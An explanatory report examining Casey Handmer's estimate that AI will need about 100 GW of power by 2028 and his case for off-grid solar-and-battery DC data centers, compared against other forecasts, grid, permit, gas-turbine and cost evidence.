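# Casey Handmer on energy as a constraint on AI compute scaling

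## Casey Handmer's estimates of how much power AI will need

Casey Handmer is a physicist and the founder of Terraform Industries, a company that makes synthetic natural gas from sunlight and air. According to the Sloan Film Summit, he studied physics and mathematics in Sydney, finished a PhD on gravitational waves at Caltech in 2015, and then worked on levitation and propulsion for the transport company Hyperloop One. XPRIZE's profile *Dr. Casey Handmer* also lists work on satellite navigation and Mars mapping at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Since 2024 Handmer has argued that AI will need hundreds of gigawatts of electricity, more than the grid and gas turbines can supply in time, and that data centers can power themselves with solar panels and batteries.

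Handmer has a commercial interest in this argument. Terraform's business depends on cheap solar power, and he says panels get cheaper as factories make more of them, so an AI industry that bought panels in bulk would help his company. In August 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *China is killing the US on energy*, that most of the well-known AI companies had called him about powering data centers, and he described his consulting fees as "extremely affordable". This interest is less likely to bias his estimate of demand than the rest of his case, because the estimate's main input comes from other people.

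AI companies use electricity for training, in which a model learns patterns from a vast body of data, and for inference, in which the finished model answers users. Both need large numbers of graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialized chips that do the calculations. These chips use less than half of the power that an AI data center consumes, and cooling accounts for a significant share of the rest, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

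### Units of power and computing

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy. A data center that continuously draws one gigawatt (GW), or a million kilowatts, uses one gigawatt-hour of energy each hour and 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Analysts who start from chips tend to work in gigawatts, while those who start from electricity bills tend to work in terawatt-hours. Some of the apparent disagreement about AI's electricity demand comes from carelessly switching between the two units.

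The nameplate capacity of a solar panel or power plant is the most power it can deliver under ideal conditions. Its capacity factor is its average output as a share of that maximum. Handmer uses a capacity factor of about 25% for solar in Texas, so 4 GW of panels there would supply 1 GW on average. Data centers similarly draw less power than they could.

Computing capacity can be measured in H100 equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in AI in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, calculates a chip's value in its *AI Chip Sales* database by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations the chip can perform per second by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents. An H100 by itself draws about 0.7 kilowatts, but a newer chip worth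 two H100s doesn't necessarily draw twice the power, because the unit measures computing rather than electricity.

### From chips to gigawatts

Handmer's first estimate, in a March 2024 blog post, was for a single 1 GW data center. It would hold roughly a million H100s, cover 20,000 acres and cost around $60 billion, including its solar panels and batteries. Each chip would account for one kilowatt, with 0.7 kW for the H100 itself and 0.3 kW for everything else. Most of the money would be spent on the data center itself, at about $50 per watt, compared with less than $4 per watt for the power supply.

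A figure for the whole industry came up in the 2025 interview. Patel cited *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that a group of forecasters published that year. As he recalled it, the forecast put the world's stock at around 10 million H100 equivalents at the time and 100 million by 2028. Handmer replied that each needs "about a kilowatt" and multiplied:

100 million H100 equivalents × 1 kilowatt = 100 million kilowatts = 100 GW

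He added that this "sounds roughly right". Handmer got 100 GW by converting a chip forecast into power, not from electricity data or from what AI companies had ordered, so any error in the forecast causes a proportional error in the power estimate. If the industry installs half as many chips, it needs 50 GW.

Handmer's figure of one kilowatt per chip is also uncertain. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the electric power industry's research institute prepared with Epoch AI, gives a peak of around 150 megawatts for the Memphis data center where Elon Musk's xAI trained its models on at least 100,000 H100s. That is about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 50% more than Handmer allowed. Newer chips need less power for the same computing capacity. OpenAI disclosed 0.2 GW of data center capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing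 the AI Chip Users explorer* converts these into 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100 equivalents, which works out to roughly 1.9, 1.6 and 1.1 kilowatts each. Epoch AI derived the chip counts from the power figures and an assumed mix of chips, so the decline reflects hardware specifications more than measured power use, but the downward trend is clear.

A kilowatt per H100 equivalent was too low for the H100s of 2024 and close to right for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, but it may be too high by 2028. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in the energy efficiency of AI hardware at roughly 40% a year. Two more years at that pace would bring OpenAI's 1.1 kilowatts below 0.6. The same 100 million H100 equivalents could therefore need about 60 to 150 GW, depending on the age of the chips and how much power goes to cooling and other equipment.

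Even the number of H100 equivalents is only a rough guide to how much AI a given amount of power can run. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times over a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6 times, because companies got more inference out of each unit of computing. Ostrovsky finds that larger models and more customers have so far outweighed the resulting savings in electricity.

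### The whole-Earth upper bound

The 2024 post also gives a much larger figure, for the computing the Earth could support if all of its sunlight powered AI. The planet receives about 173,000 terawatts from the sun. Handmer divided this by the 700 watts an H100 uses to get 247 trillion GPUs, then multiplied by 60 trillion operations per second for each GPU to get about 1.5 × 10^28 operations per second.

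Two of Handmer's stated assumptions are physically impossible. The first is that solar panels convert 100% of sunlight into electricity, which thermodynamics rules out. The panels he described to Patel convert 25%. The second is that panels cover all of the Earth's land and ocean. Even then, they would miss much of the 173,000 terawatts, because the atmosphere reflects or absorbs around half of it before it reaches the surface. The 700-watt figure also excludes cooling, which Handmer's own figure of a kilowatt per chip includes.

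More realistic values of half the sunlight, 25% efficiency and a kilowatt per chip reduce the total from 247 trillion to about 22 trillion GPUs, which is still over 200,000 times the 100 million in the 2028 forecast. The calculation shows that sunlight itself will not run short for a very long time, but it does not help estimate what AI companies will want in 2028 or 2035. Handmer found it hard to imagine the chip industry making even 100 billion H100s. He also wrote in the same post that the world has about 20 years before solar panels cover it, but this extrapolates recent growth and should carry little weight as a forecast.

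Handmer also expressed the total in human minds, but his figures are inconsistent. The 2024 post puts a human brain at 100 quadrillion operations per second and calls this equivalent to 1,000 H100s. (At 60 trillion operations per second each, it would be closer to 1,700, the ratio behind the post's total of about 150 billion human equivalents.) In the 2025 conversation, Handmer equated a megawatt of H100s with 1,000 humans, and Patel said that one H100 matches a brain. This differs from the 2024 estimate by a factor of about a thousand, and neither man explained why. Part of the gap may come from different assumptions about numerical precision, since chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers. Handmer also allowed ten acres of solar for each megawatt but then credited a single acre with a thousand humans, when his own numbers give a hundred. The 100 GW estimate is unaffected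 because it doesn't depend on a comparison with brains, but his statements about how many minds a given area of panels could support are too inconsistent to use.

### Measurements and other forecasts

The 100 GW forecast can now be compared with data on chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Its researchers multiplied the number of chips of each type by the chip's maximum rated power, then by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. The result is the capacity needed to run every chip at full power at once. Actual consumption was lower, partly because some of the chips had not yet been installed.

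Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the latest count of chips. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold around 20 million H100 equivalents, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, and the stock had tripled over the year. If it kept tripling every year, cumulative sales would pass 100 million around the middle of 2027, and the number running would pass it by the end of that year. The forecast that Patel cited therefore looks roughly on schedule, or slightly cautious.

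Power use grows more slowly than computing because chips improve. Ostrovsky describes data center power requirements as roughly doubling every year, which would take 30 GW at the end of 2025 to 60 GW a year later and 120 GW at the end of 2027. Epoch AI warns that rapid growth in spending is not guaranteed after 2026, but reaching 100 GW does not require much more growth. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. At Handmer's $50 per watt, three years of spending at that level would buy 60 GW, bringing the total to about 90 GW by the end of 2028 with no further growth in spending.

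Published forecasts vary much more, mainly because they count different things. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, cites a projection for AI data centers by the research organization RAND. Joule Post's *How Much Energy Does an AI Data Center Use?* (2026) gives the newest official forecasts for data centers of every kind, one from the International Energy Agency (IEA) for the world and one from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for the United States. The table converts the IEA and Berkeley forecasts from terawatt-hours into average power.

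| Forecast | What it covers | Year | GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handmer, from the *AI 2027* chip count | AI worldwide, capacity | 2028 | 100 |
| RAND, in ITU | AI worldwide, capacity | 2027 | 68 |
| RAND, in ITU | AI worldwide, capacity | 2030 | up to 327 |
| EPRI | AI in the US, capacity | 2030 | over 50 |
| Ostrovsky | AI in the US, if the trend continues | 2030 | 100 |
| IEA, in Joule Post | All data centers worldwide, average draw (950 TWh) | 2030 | 108 |
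| Berkeley Lab, in Joule Post | All US data centers, average draw (649 TWh) | 2030 | 74 |

Steady growth between RAND's two figures would give about 115 GW in 2028, close to Handmer's number. But RAND, like Handmer, projected from the growth of chip supply, so the match is weaker support than it looks. The IEA's forecast conflicts with Handmer's number because it implies that all the world's data centers, including those that do no AI work, will draw an average of 108 GW in 2030. That would leave no room for 100 GW of constant AI demand in 2028.

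Much of the conflict comes from comparing capacity with consumption. The consulting firm Gartner, whose figures Joule Post also reports, expects AI servers to use 175 TWh in 2026, up from 95 TWh in 2025, or an average of 20 GW, up from 11 GW. The 11 GW is only about a third of Epoch AI's 30 GW for the end of 2025, but Epoch AI counted chips not yet installed, assumed full load and included cooling. Fast growth during 2025 also makes the average for the year lower than the level in December. Two more years at Gartner's rate of growth would bring AI servers alone to an average of about 68 GW in 2028. The IEA expects total data center consumption to grow more slowly, by about 14% a year to 2030, while Gartner expects it to grow by 26% in 2026. The IEA may be right that growth will slow, but there was little sign of that in 2026.

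On this evidence, 100 GW is a reasonable estimate of AI's worldwide power capacity in 2028, though for the end of that year it looks more likely to be too low than too high. It is probably too high as an estimate of average consumption. Handmer did not say which he meant, but capacity is more relevant for his purposes because the power supply must be able to meet the full load.

His estimate also doesn't distinguish between training and inference. He treats the world's chips as one pool, and mentions the two together only to say that a data center could cut its power use during several bad days in a row without compromising either. The distinction matters because a training run has traditionally needed all its power in one place, whereas operators can spread inference over many sites. EPRI puts the largest training runs at 100 to 150 megawatts each in 2025, rising to 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and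 over 4 GW by 2030. This forecast reflects growth in training computation of 4.2 times a year since 2018. More efficient hardware and longer runs, which spread the same energy over more days, offset part of the increase, but runs already last more than 100 days and developers are reluctant to extend them much further. Ostrovsky's more recent figure is 10 GW for a single run by the end of the decade if trends continue.

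It is unclear how much of the total will go to such runs. OpenAI and Google have reported using similar amounts of power for training and inference, and EPRI expects inference's share to grow because of models that reason at length before answering. If training keeps a large share, the industry will need some sites of several gigawatts, or groups of sites that can train a model together. Developers have already synchronized training across data centers 15 to 50 miles apart.

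## Whether grid connections, permits and gas turbines limit AI growth

Handmer considers chips scarcer than electricity for AI companies. He told Patel that chips will always be the hardest input to make, and that the buildout can go only as fast as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC raises production, with everything else following behind. In his view, power holds a company back only if it depends on suppliers that cannot expand at that pace, such as electric utilities and gas turbine makers. He very much doubts that a shortage of solar panels will ever delay a data center, because dozens of manufacturers around the world compete to sell them.

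### Price and availability

Handmer says that hyperscalers, the companies that build very large data centers, care about getting power and hardly at all about its price. He gives the example of a chatbot subscription that costs about $100 a month and is worth perhaps $1,000 to the customer. Serving the customer costs about $1 per million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), of which about 10 cents is electricity. If electricity cost a hundred times as much, the 10 cents would become $10, which the company could cover by raising the subscription to $110.

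The example assumes the customer uses only a million tokens a month, but someone who runs software agents all day may use far more. At 50 million tokens, electricity would cost $5, and a hundredfold price increase, which nobody expects, would add nearly $500 to a $100 subscription. If electricity is a tenth of the cost of serving customers, doubling its price adds 10% to that cost for both light and heavy users, and most AI companies could absorb the increase.

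Figures from the builders also indicate that a company that waits a year for cheaper power gives up much more than it saves. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate that a power plant for a 1 GW off-grid data center costs about $5 billion. They estimate that the same gigawatt can earn up to $100 billion a year from inference at gross margins above 90%, so the plant would pay for itself in about 20 days. That revenue is a best case, and chips that do research or training earn nothing directly. But at a tenth of the revenue and the same margin, the plant would still pay for itself in about seven months.

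### Chips or power as the main limit

In 2025, several organizations disagreed with Handmer's ranking. CSIS, a Washington think tank, treated electricity as the tightest constraint on American computing capacity in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. The think tank IFP called new power capacity the main technological barrier to building 5 GW clusters in the United States within five years. Anthropic, which would benefit from faster permits, warned of yearslong regulatory delays to data centers, power plants and transmission lines.

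Judging by Epoch AI's chip counts, there was probably no large stockpile of AI chips waiting for electricity at the end of 2025. Of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by then, 12 to 16 million were already running. With the stock tripling every year, that gap implies a delay of only two and a half to five and a half months between sale and use, and shipping and installation could explain most of it. This rough test would miss chips that companies never ordered because they had no power for them. But the chip industry also had shortages. According to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, AI chips face a shortage of high-bandwidth memory that will probably last through at least the end of 2027.

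Power may later become a tighter limit than chips. AI World's *From the chip to the grid* (2026) describes a model by Alec Litowitz, Nick Polson and Vadim Sokolov in which chips limited American AI output at 2024 levels and power becomes the limit by 2028. This forecast deserves little weight, because the model's energy ceiling on output is about 350 times actual output.

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025) argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky, writing for Epoch AI in July 2026, says American supply will "probably" keep up with AI. US generation has not grown for decades, but neither has demand, and inflation-adjusted prices have stayed roughly flat, so the lack of growth is poor evidence that the country cannot build more. Companies that can afford the chips can also afford the power, a premise Handmer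 shares. He and Epoch AI differ mainly over which sources of power will expand. Ostrovsky expects gas turbines to supply much of the new power, while Handmer expects them to run out.

### The grid, and batteries as a partial substitute

Before a new power plant can connect, the grid operator must study how it will change power flows and whether the lines need upgrades. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* reports that the median plant waited less than 20 months for this in 2005 and 55 months by 2023. Large customers also wait years for their own connections, so both delays can hold up a new gigawatt of demand.

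Handmer doesn't expect the grid to get cheaper or easier to build. He says generating another unit of power costs relatively little, but delivering it requires crews to string and maintain wires in awkward places, and utilities spend years in court over land for new lines. He argues that batteries can replace some transmission. A transmission line moves power from where it is cheap to where it is expensive, and a battery stores power when it is cheap and releases it when it is expensive. A battery next to a solar farm can store the midday surplus and release it at dusk perhaps 300 days a year. The highest-voltage lines reach their peak load only rarely, such as during bad weather. As batteries take over the routine work, the owners of these lines earn less from them but face rising costs.

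Handmer admits that every forecaster he respects in this area disagrees with him. Batteries are limited as a replacement for transmission lines because they need a power source nearby to charge them. A line can bring power from a sunny or windy region during a week of bad local weather, whereas most batteries, as Ostrovsky points out, discharge within a few hours. Batteries therefore replace lines best where there is plenty of land for solar and little need to import power, as in west Texas but not northern Virginia.

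Batteries also strengthen the case for staying connected to the grid. The US grid has spare capacity at almost all times, because utilities build for the few hours of highest demand. S&P Global's *Navigating US data center energy demand* finds that about 70 GW is spare even in the tightest hours, compared with requests for 85 GW of new data centers by 2030. The shortfall is larger than the 15 GW difference, because serving 85 GW reliably takes about 100 GW of capacity and much of the surplus is in the wrong regions. But Ostrovsky cites an estimate that data centers could free up 76 GW by cutting their annual consumption by 0.25% at peak times. That equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year, and an on-site battery could cover part of it while the chips keep running.

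Handmer described to Patel a data center that takes over the power line of a closed aluminum smelter, pays an underused power plant to run more often, and promises to stop drawing power when the utility asks. He thought only a handful of American sites would suit this arrangement. Texas has since approved a similar one. According to Holbrook and colleagues, the project, approved in May 2026, pairs a 760 MW data center with an existing gas plant in Freestone County. Under such arrangements, the data center must cut its use or switch to backup power, and the plant must return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes of an instruction. Ostrovsky cautions that if flexible operation were easy, data centers would already be doing it. But a company that can get a flexible grid connection needs far fewer solar panels and batteries than one with no grid connection.

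### Permits

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects they fund, approve or carry out. Handmer says a solar developer will probably trigger the law even on private land and then face a four-year review. He wants the government to exempt solar as a category. Alternatively, he would put money in escrow to guarantee that the developer removes the panels after 20 years and lets the land return to desert.

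Handmer's account of NEPA is too broad. A project on private land falls under the law only if it involves a federal agency, for example because it needs a federal permit or crosses federal land. Much of Texas is private, so a developer there can often avoid NEPA. But in Nevada, which Handmer also suggested for solar, the federal government owns most of the land. In 2023, Congress also set a two-year deadline for the most thorough reviews, although agencies can extend it.

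Handmer says Texas builds ten times as much as California, though he did not say over what period or by what measure. NEPA alone cannot explain that difference, because the same law applies in both states. His complaint about Southern California fits the comparison better. He says regulators there can treat a solar farm like a chemical plant, and a biologist's discovery of a tuft of grass can block a site between a rocket test stand and a real chemical plant. A federal exemption would leave state and local rules like these in place.

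Federal policy has become less friendly to solar since Handmer began making the argument. Krugman, in *AI Is Power-Hungry*, writes that the Trump administration has ended many clean energy subsidies and tried to block solar and wind projects. Krugman is a fierce critic of the administration, but if he is right, sites that need no federal approval have become more valuable.

Solar farms avoid the air-quality permits that can delay gas plants, because panels burn nothing. Holbrook and colleagues explain that a plant able to emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year must generally go through a full federal air-quality review, which can add years. A gas plant with good pollution controls, running all year, reaches that threshold for nitrogen oxides at about 259 MW, well below what a large AI campus needs.

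This advantage is smaller in Texas, however, because the permissive rules that Handmer likes there also help his competitors. Regulators took less than four weeks and charged a $900 fee to authorize a proposed 560 MW plant of fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it.

### Gas turbines

Handmer told Patel in August 2025 that buyers had already claimed every turbine due before about 2030. A manufacturer could build more factories, but he thinks a bank would hesitate to finance them because a new plant would take three to five years to start paying off and would then have to run at capacity for 20 years. In the meantime, the AI boom might end, China might invade Taiwan, or a competitor might get ahead. Even if none of this happened, the manufacturer would have to sell turbines in the 2040s against solar panels and batteries, which are already cheap.

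Patel objected that memory-chip makers had made the same excuse and then expanded. Handmer agreed, and said that a supplier who claims it can't expand really means "Write me a check." He never explained why turbine makers wouldn't also expand if they were paid to.

The backlog has grown since then. GE Vernova's orders rose from 100 GW to 116 GW in the second quarter of 2026, and the company was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy had nearly 70 GW on order and lead times of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). These orders come from utilities as well as data centers. Handmer was right about the wait for turbines but too pessimistic about expansion, since Siemens is adding manufacturing capacity.

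Some of the backlog is also speculative. Holbrook and colleagues describe buyers who put down deposits on turbines without having a data center to power, and a market where they resell their places in the queue. In one public case the buyer paid 16% above the factory price for an earlier slot, or 46% including all costs. This supports Handmer's view that companies will pay for speed. It also means they could still get a turbine early in 2026 for a premium far smaller than his hundredfold example allows.

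### Engines and fuel cells

Data centers can burn gas in machines other than turbines, so the turbine shortage does not leave solar as the only alternative. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of firm orders for behind-the-meter equipment to power AI, about 20 GW of it ordered in the second quarter of 2026. Most early orders were for turbines. As those sold out, buyers moved to fuel cells and to reciprocating engines, which work like truck engines and produce 0.5 to 20 MW each. The number of manufacturers with data center orders of several hundred megawatts rose from 12 to 22 in a year. INNIO, which makes the Jenbacher engine, plans to expand from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to around 10 GW by 2030. OpenAI is about to open an off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with more than 500 of these engines.

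This is the strongest evidence against the turbine argument. Handmer reasoned that gas could supply one gigawatt a year indefinitely, but not 50 or 100. He was thinking of a few makers of large, expensive machines and did not consider that dozens of engine companies could enter the market.

Although 75 GW of generating capacity is on order, Holbrook and colleagues expect only about 3 GW of American computing capacity to run on behind-the-meter power by the end of 2026, perhaps a twentieth of all AI capacity worldwide. They forecast several years of growth above 100%. If capacity only doubled each year, 3 GW would become 12 GW at the end of 2028 and 48 GW at the end of 2030. SemiAnalysis sells its energy data to the industry and was early to predict the boom in on-site gas, so it has some stake in being right. The IEA more cautiously projects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas at data centers by 2030.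 It also calculates that reliable on-site power takes 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center uses, so the 75 GW on order could support only about 44 to 58 GW of demand.

Problems at early projects justify some caution. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* reported in July 2026 that an off-grid site in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and ran on diesel generators while wildfire smoke was already polluting the air. A campus built for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, reportedly went offline for days at a time because of faults in its power and cooling equipment. The energy investor Jigar Shah told Axios that much of the planned off-grid capacity will never be built.

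Project Jupiter, a campus of about 2.5 GW that Oracle is developing in New Mexico, has had trouble with its permits and gas pipeline, but not with the supply of machines. The developer first proposed two separate turbine plants, each with emissions just below the federal limit. After more than 7,000 public comments and the prospect of a hearing, it withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells. In July the state's top land official rejected the pipeline's route, and in August the New Mexico Supreme Court suspended the new air permit proceedings. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 at the earliest and the full supply in mid-2028.

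On this evidence, a shortage of turbines will not stop AI growth, but permits, pipelines and construction could delay on-site gas power by years. The IEA doubts that large-scale on-site generation is faster than connecting to the grid. Most capacity AI companies add before 2028 will probably still depend on a grid connection.

### Which obstacles an off-grid solar site would share

A data center that ran entirely on its own solar panels and batteries would not need a place in the interconnection queue, a turbine, a pipeline or an air permit for its main power supply. Project Jupiter would have avoided most of its delays this way, but three other problems would remain.

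The first is labor. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that American data center construction will be 288,000 workers short in 2027, and electricians account for about 30% of the hours on site. Solar fields need electricians too. Patel suggested that installing the panels for a 5 GW project in the desert might take 30,000 people, and Handmer did not dispute the number.

Off-grid projects also struggle to get financing. Lenders want the developer to have a customer under contract, customers want a credible schedule before they sign, and the developer needs money for equipment before it can offer that schedule. Solar projects have the same problem because the owner pays for nearly all of the energy in advance.

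The remaining problem with solar panels and batteries is that circuit breakers may fail to trip during a short circuit. An engine or turbine delivers five to ten times its normal current during a short circuit, which trips the breakers. Panels and batteries feed conventional alternating-current systems through inverters, whose electronics limit the surge to about 1.2 to 2 times normal. Special inverters and spinning machines called synchronous condensers can solve this, at extra cost. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that no source of off-grid power overcomes every obstacle.

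Running data centers on off-grid solar would reduce local opposition but not end it. The IEA reports that communities are pushing back against data centers as concerns about electricity prices and the environment grow. Axios reports that residents near the off-grid site in Virginia complained of burning lungs and noise while it ran on diesel. A site that ran only on panels and batteries would avoid the worst of these complaints because it would burn no fuel and take no power from the local grid. But a town's ban on data centers would also cover solar-powered ones, and a solar site takes up far more land than a gas-powered one. Handmer proposes building in parts of Texas where nobody lives.

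### Data centers in orbit

Data centers in orbit would not need land permits. Handmer pointed out to Patel that a satellite in constant sunlight needs no battery, only a panel and a chip. The main obstacle is launch cost, now about $1,500 per kilogram. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) calculates that power in orbit would cost the same as off-grid solar on the ground if launch cost about $250 per kilogram. For a complete data center to match the cost of one on the ground, launch would have to fall to about $100 per kilogram, partly because nobody can replace failed chips in orbit. At that price, five years of a 1 GW data center would cost about $35 billion in orbit and $37 billion on the ground with solar and gas backup. The estimate depends on SpaceX reusing its Starship rocket about ten times, and Forethought does not expect orbit to hold a meaningful share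 of computing before 2030.

SpaceX plans to start earlier. Its *Starmind* describes a satellite that supplies its chips with an average of 120 kilowatts, and a factory in Bastrop, Texas, that could begin deploying thousands of these satellites as soon as late 2027. One gigawatt would take more than 8,000 satellites, so the first few thousand would add little to an industry that may need 100 GW by 2028. They would also need the same scarce chips as data centers on the ground. Forethought expects that by the time launches are cheap enough, chip production may be the limit on computing in orbit.

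## How a data center would run on solar panels and batteries alone

Solar panels produce direct current (DC), which batteries and computer chips also use. The grid and most buildings use alternating current (AC), so a conventional solar-powered data center converts the panels' output to AC with inverters and then back to DC at the servers. Each conversion wastes energy and needs costly equipment. Handmer's design uses only DC, with no grid connection, turbine, inverter or transformer.

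The site would still need some power conversion. Handmer told Patel that it wouldn't need a DC-to-DC converter and could use a buck converter or relays to match the panels, batteries and chips, but a buck converter is itself a DC-to-DC converter. Large sites need more of this equipment, because sending power across miles of panels at low voltage takes very high currents and thick cables. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) models a DC campus whose converters raise the voltage to send power across the site and lower it again at the data hall. Dividing the campus into small blocks, each with its own panels and batteries, avoids these voltage changes and costs about 2% less.

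Newkirk and colleagues find that a DC system costs 18% less on average than an equivalent AC one. Nearly half of the saving comes from wasting less energy, and the rest from not buying inverters and other AC equipment. Their estimate assumes a mature supply chain, which doesn't exist yet. Some equipment that protects DC circuits from faults is not yet on the market, and most electricians have trained on AC.

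The batteries would also have to handle sudden changes in demand. When thousands of chips train a model together, they compute and exchange data in unison. NVIDIA reports that a rack's power use can swing between about 30% and 100% in milliseconds. Newkirk and colleagues think ordinary lithium iron phosphate batteries can respond quickly enough, but some sites may need supercapacitors as well.

### Panels, batteries and land for one megawatt

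Handmer worked through an example for Patel in 2025, starting with a single rack of servers that draws 1 MW. At a capacity factor of 25%, supplying that on average takes 4 MW of panels. Winter days are short and some are cloudy, so he multiplied by 2.5:

1 MW ÷ 0.25 × 2.5 = 10 MW of panels

He added 24 megawatt-hours (MWh) of batteries, enough to run the rack for a day. That is six Tesla Megapacks, each about one truckload. The panels would cover 10 acres.

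The 2024 post allowed 20 acres per megawatt. *Direct Current Data Centers*, which Handmer wrote with Matt Weickert in January 2026, allows 15 acres and 15 MWh of batteries per megawatt. Its cost figures imply about 15 MW of panels, so the newer design has about 50% more panels than the 2025 example and over a third less storage. With more panels, the batteries can recharge even on a dull day, so they only need to last through a long winter night.

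Handmer's land figures are too low for an ordinary solar farm. At noon an acre receives about 4 MW of sunlight, so 25% efficient panels can produce 1 MW only if they cover the whole acre, leaving no room for roads or gaps between rows. Newkirk and colleagues allow 4.17 acres per megawatt of panels. At that spacing, the 2025 design would need about 42 acres and the 2026 design about 63.

Fifteen megawatts of panels could produce an average of 3.75 MW, nearly four times what the site uses, so most of the power would go to waste. Handmer suggested to Patel that a nearby town could take the surplus at almost no cost. But he also wants to build where nobody lives, and the surplus would disappear in the same bad weather that leaves the town short of power.

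### Why the uptime target fell

In 2025 Handmer said a company that spends this much on chips should want 99.99% utilization to get the most tokens per dollar from the whole project. That allows 53 minutes of lost computing a year. The 2026 post lowers the target to between 99% and 99.9%, which allows about 9 to 88 hours a year.

The lower target makes more sense at the post's prices. A 1 MW site costs about $56 million, including $50 million for chips. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% increases its output by 0.09%, which is worth about $50,000. That would buy 250 kilowatt-hours of batteries, but they would run the site for only 15 minutes, which is little help after several cloudy days. Going from 99% to 99.9% is worth ten times as much, so that choice is less clear.

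Newkirk and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by valuing lost computing at the price of renting an H100, $2.40 an hour. They find that going from 90% to 99% pays in every American climate zone they tested except Seattle's, but going to 99.9% doesn't pay in any of the zones. This supports the low end of Handmer's new range.

Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* reports that a solar and battery project at the data center company Crusoe achieved 99.2% availability over seven months. Crusoe is expanding the project from four modular data centers to 24. However, seven months is less than a full year, and the worst weeks of winter determine how many panels and batteries a site needs.

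### The simulation

Handmer and Weickert sized the panels and batteries by simulating a year of Texas sunlight. At each step, the program compares the panels' output with the data center's demand. Any surplus charges a simulated battery, and any shortfall drains it. The program repeats this for thousands of combinations of panel and battery sizes and finds which gives the most tokens per dollar.

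A controller in the simulation slows the chips before the battery runs out. Handmer gave Patel the example of an operator who sees three cloudy days in the forecast. Cutting power use by 5% immediately can avoid a 50% cut on the third day. He said this could reduce the computing lost each year from 24 hours to five and still achieve four nines (99.99%). Losing five hours a year works out to 99.94%, which is below four nines but better than the 2026 target.

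The exact mix of panels and batteries has little effect on cost, because more of one can replace some of the other. When Newkirk and colleagues ran their optimization repeatedly, the panel and battery sizes varied by 5% to 7%, but the cost varied by only about 1%.

The choice of weather data matters more. Newkirk and colleagues find that cost depends much more on a site's worst five days of sunlight than on its average. A dry site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California receive about the same sunlight over a year, but solar power costs $0.21 per kilowatt-hour at the Colorado site and $0.61 at the California one. A simulation of a single year can easily miss the worst cloudy spell of a decade. Their own model uses a typical year, and rerunning it with actual weather from 2010 to 2023 raised the cost by a median of about 5%. For Texas, the error from using one year is probably modest,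 but it could be much larger at a few sites.

### How much power throttling saves

The controller relies on the fact that slowing a chip slightly cuts its power use by a larger percentage than its speed. A chip's power use rises with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage, and a faster clock needs a higher voltage. If voltage rises in proportion to speed, power rises with the cube of speed. Running at 97% speed then takes 0.97³, or about 91%, of full power, so giving up 3% of output saves about 9% of the power.

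This applies only to the GPUs, which Epoch AI finds account for about 40% of an AI data center's power. If the rest of the load doesn't change, a 9% saving on the GPUs reduces the site's power use by 3.5%. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* gives a GPU share of 50% to 60% for hyperscale data centers, which would raise the saving to about 5%. The cooling load also falls somewhat because the chips produce less heat.

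With Epoch AI's figure for the GPUs' share of site power, running 3% slower would extend a 15-hour battery by about half an hour, compared with nearly an hour and a half if the cube rule applied to all of the site's power. Deeper cuts work less well, because at half speed the GPUs would use an eighth of their normal power, but the site would still draw 65% of its full load to do 50% of the work. Switching off half the racks, along with their cooling, would save more. Throttling is useful for small, early reductions, but it can't replace much of the battery.

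### The cost compared with gas

Handmer and Weickert compare solar with a gas turbine over ten years. The chips cost $50,000 per kilowatt either way. Their other assumptions give these costs for each megawatt:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 15 MW at $200 per kW | $3.0 million |
| Batteries | 15 MWh at $200 per kWh | $3.0 million |
| **Solar total** | | **$6.0 million** |
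| Gas turbine | 1 MW at $2,500 per kW | $2.5 million |
| Gas | 87,600 MWh at $55 per MWh | $4.8 million |
| **Gas total** | | **$7.3 million** |

Solar saves $1.3 million, or about 2% of the cost of the whole data center. The post's general rule is that solar is cheaper if 1.3 times the cost of batteries per kilowatt-hour, plus the cost of solar per kilowatt, is less than $500. At the post's prices, the sum is 1.3 × $200 + $200 = $460, so solar is slightly cheaper.

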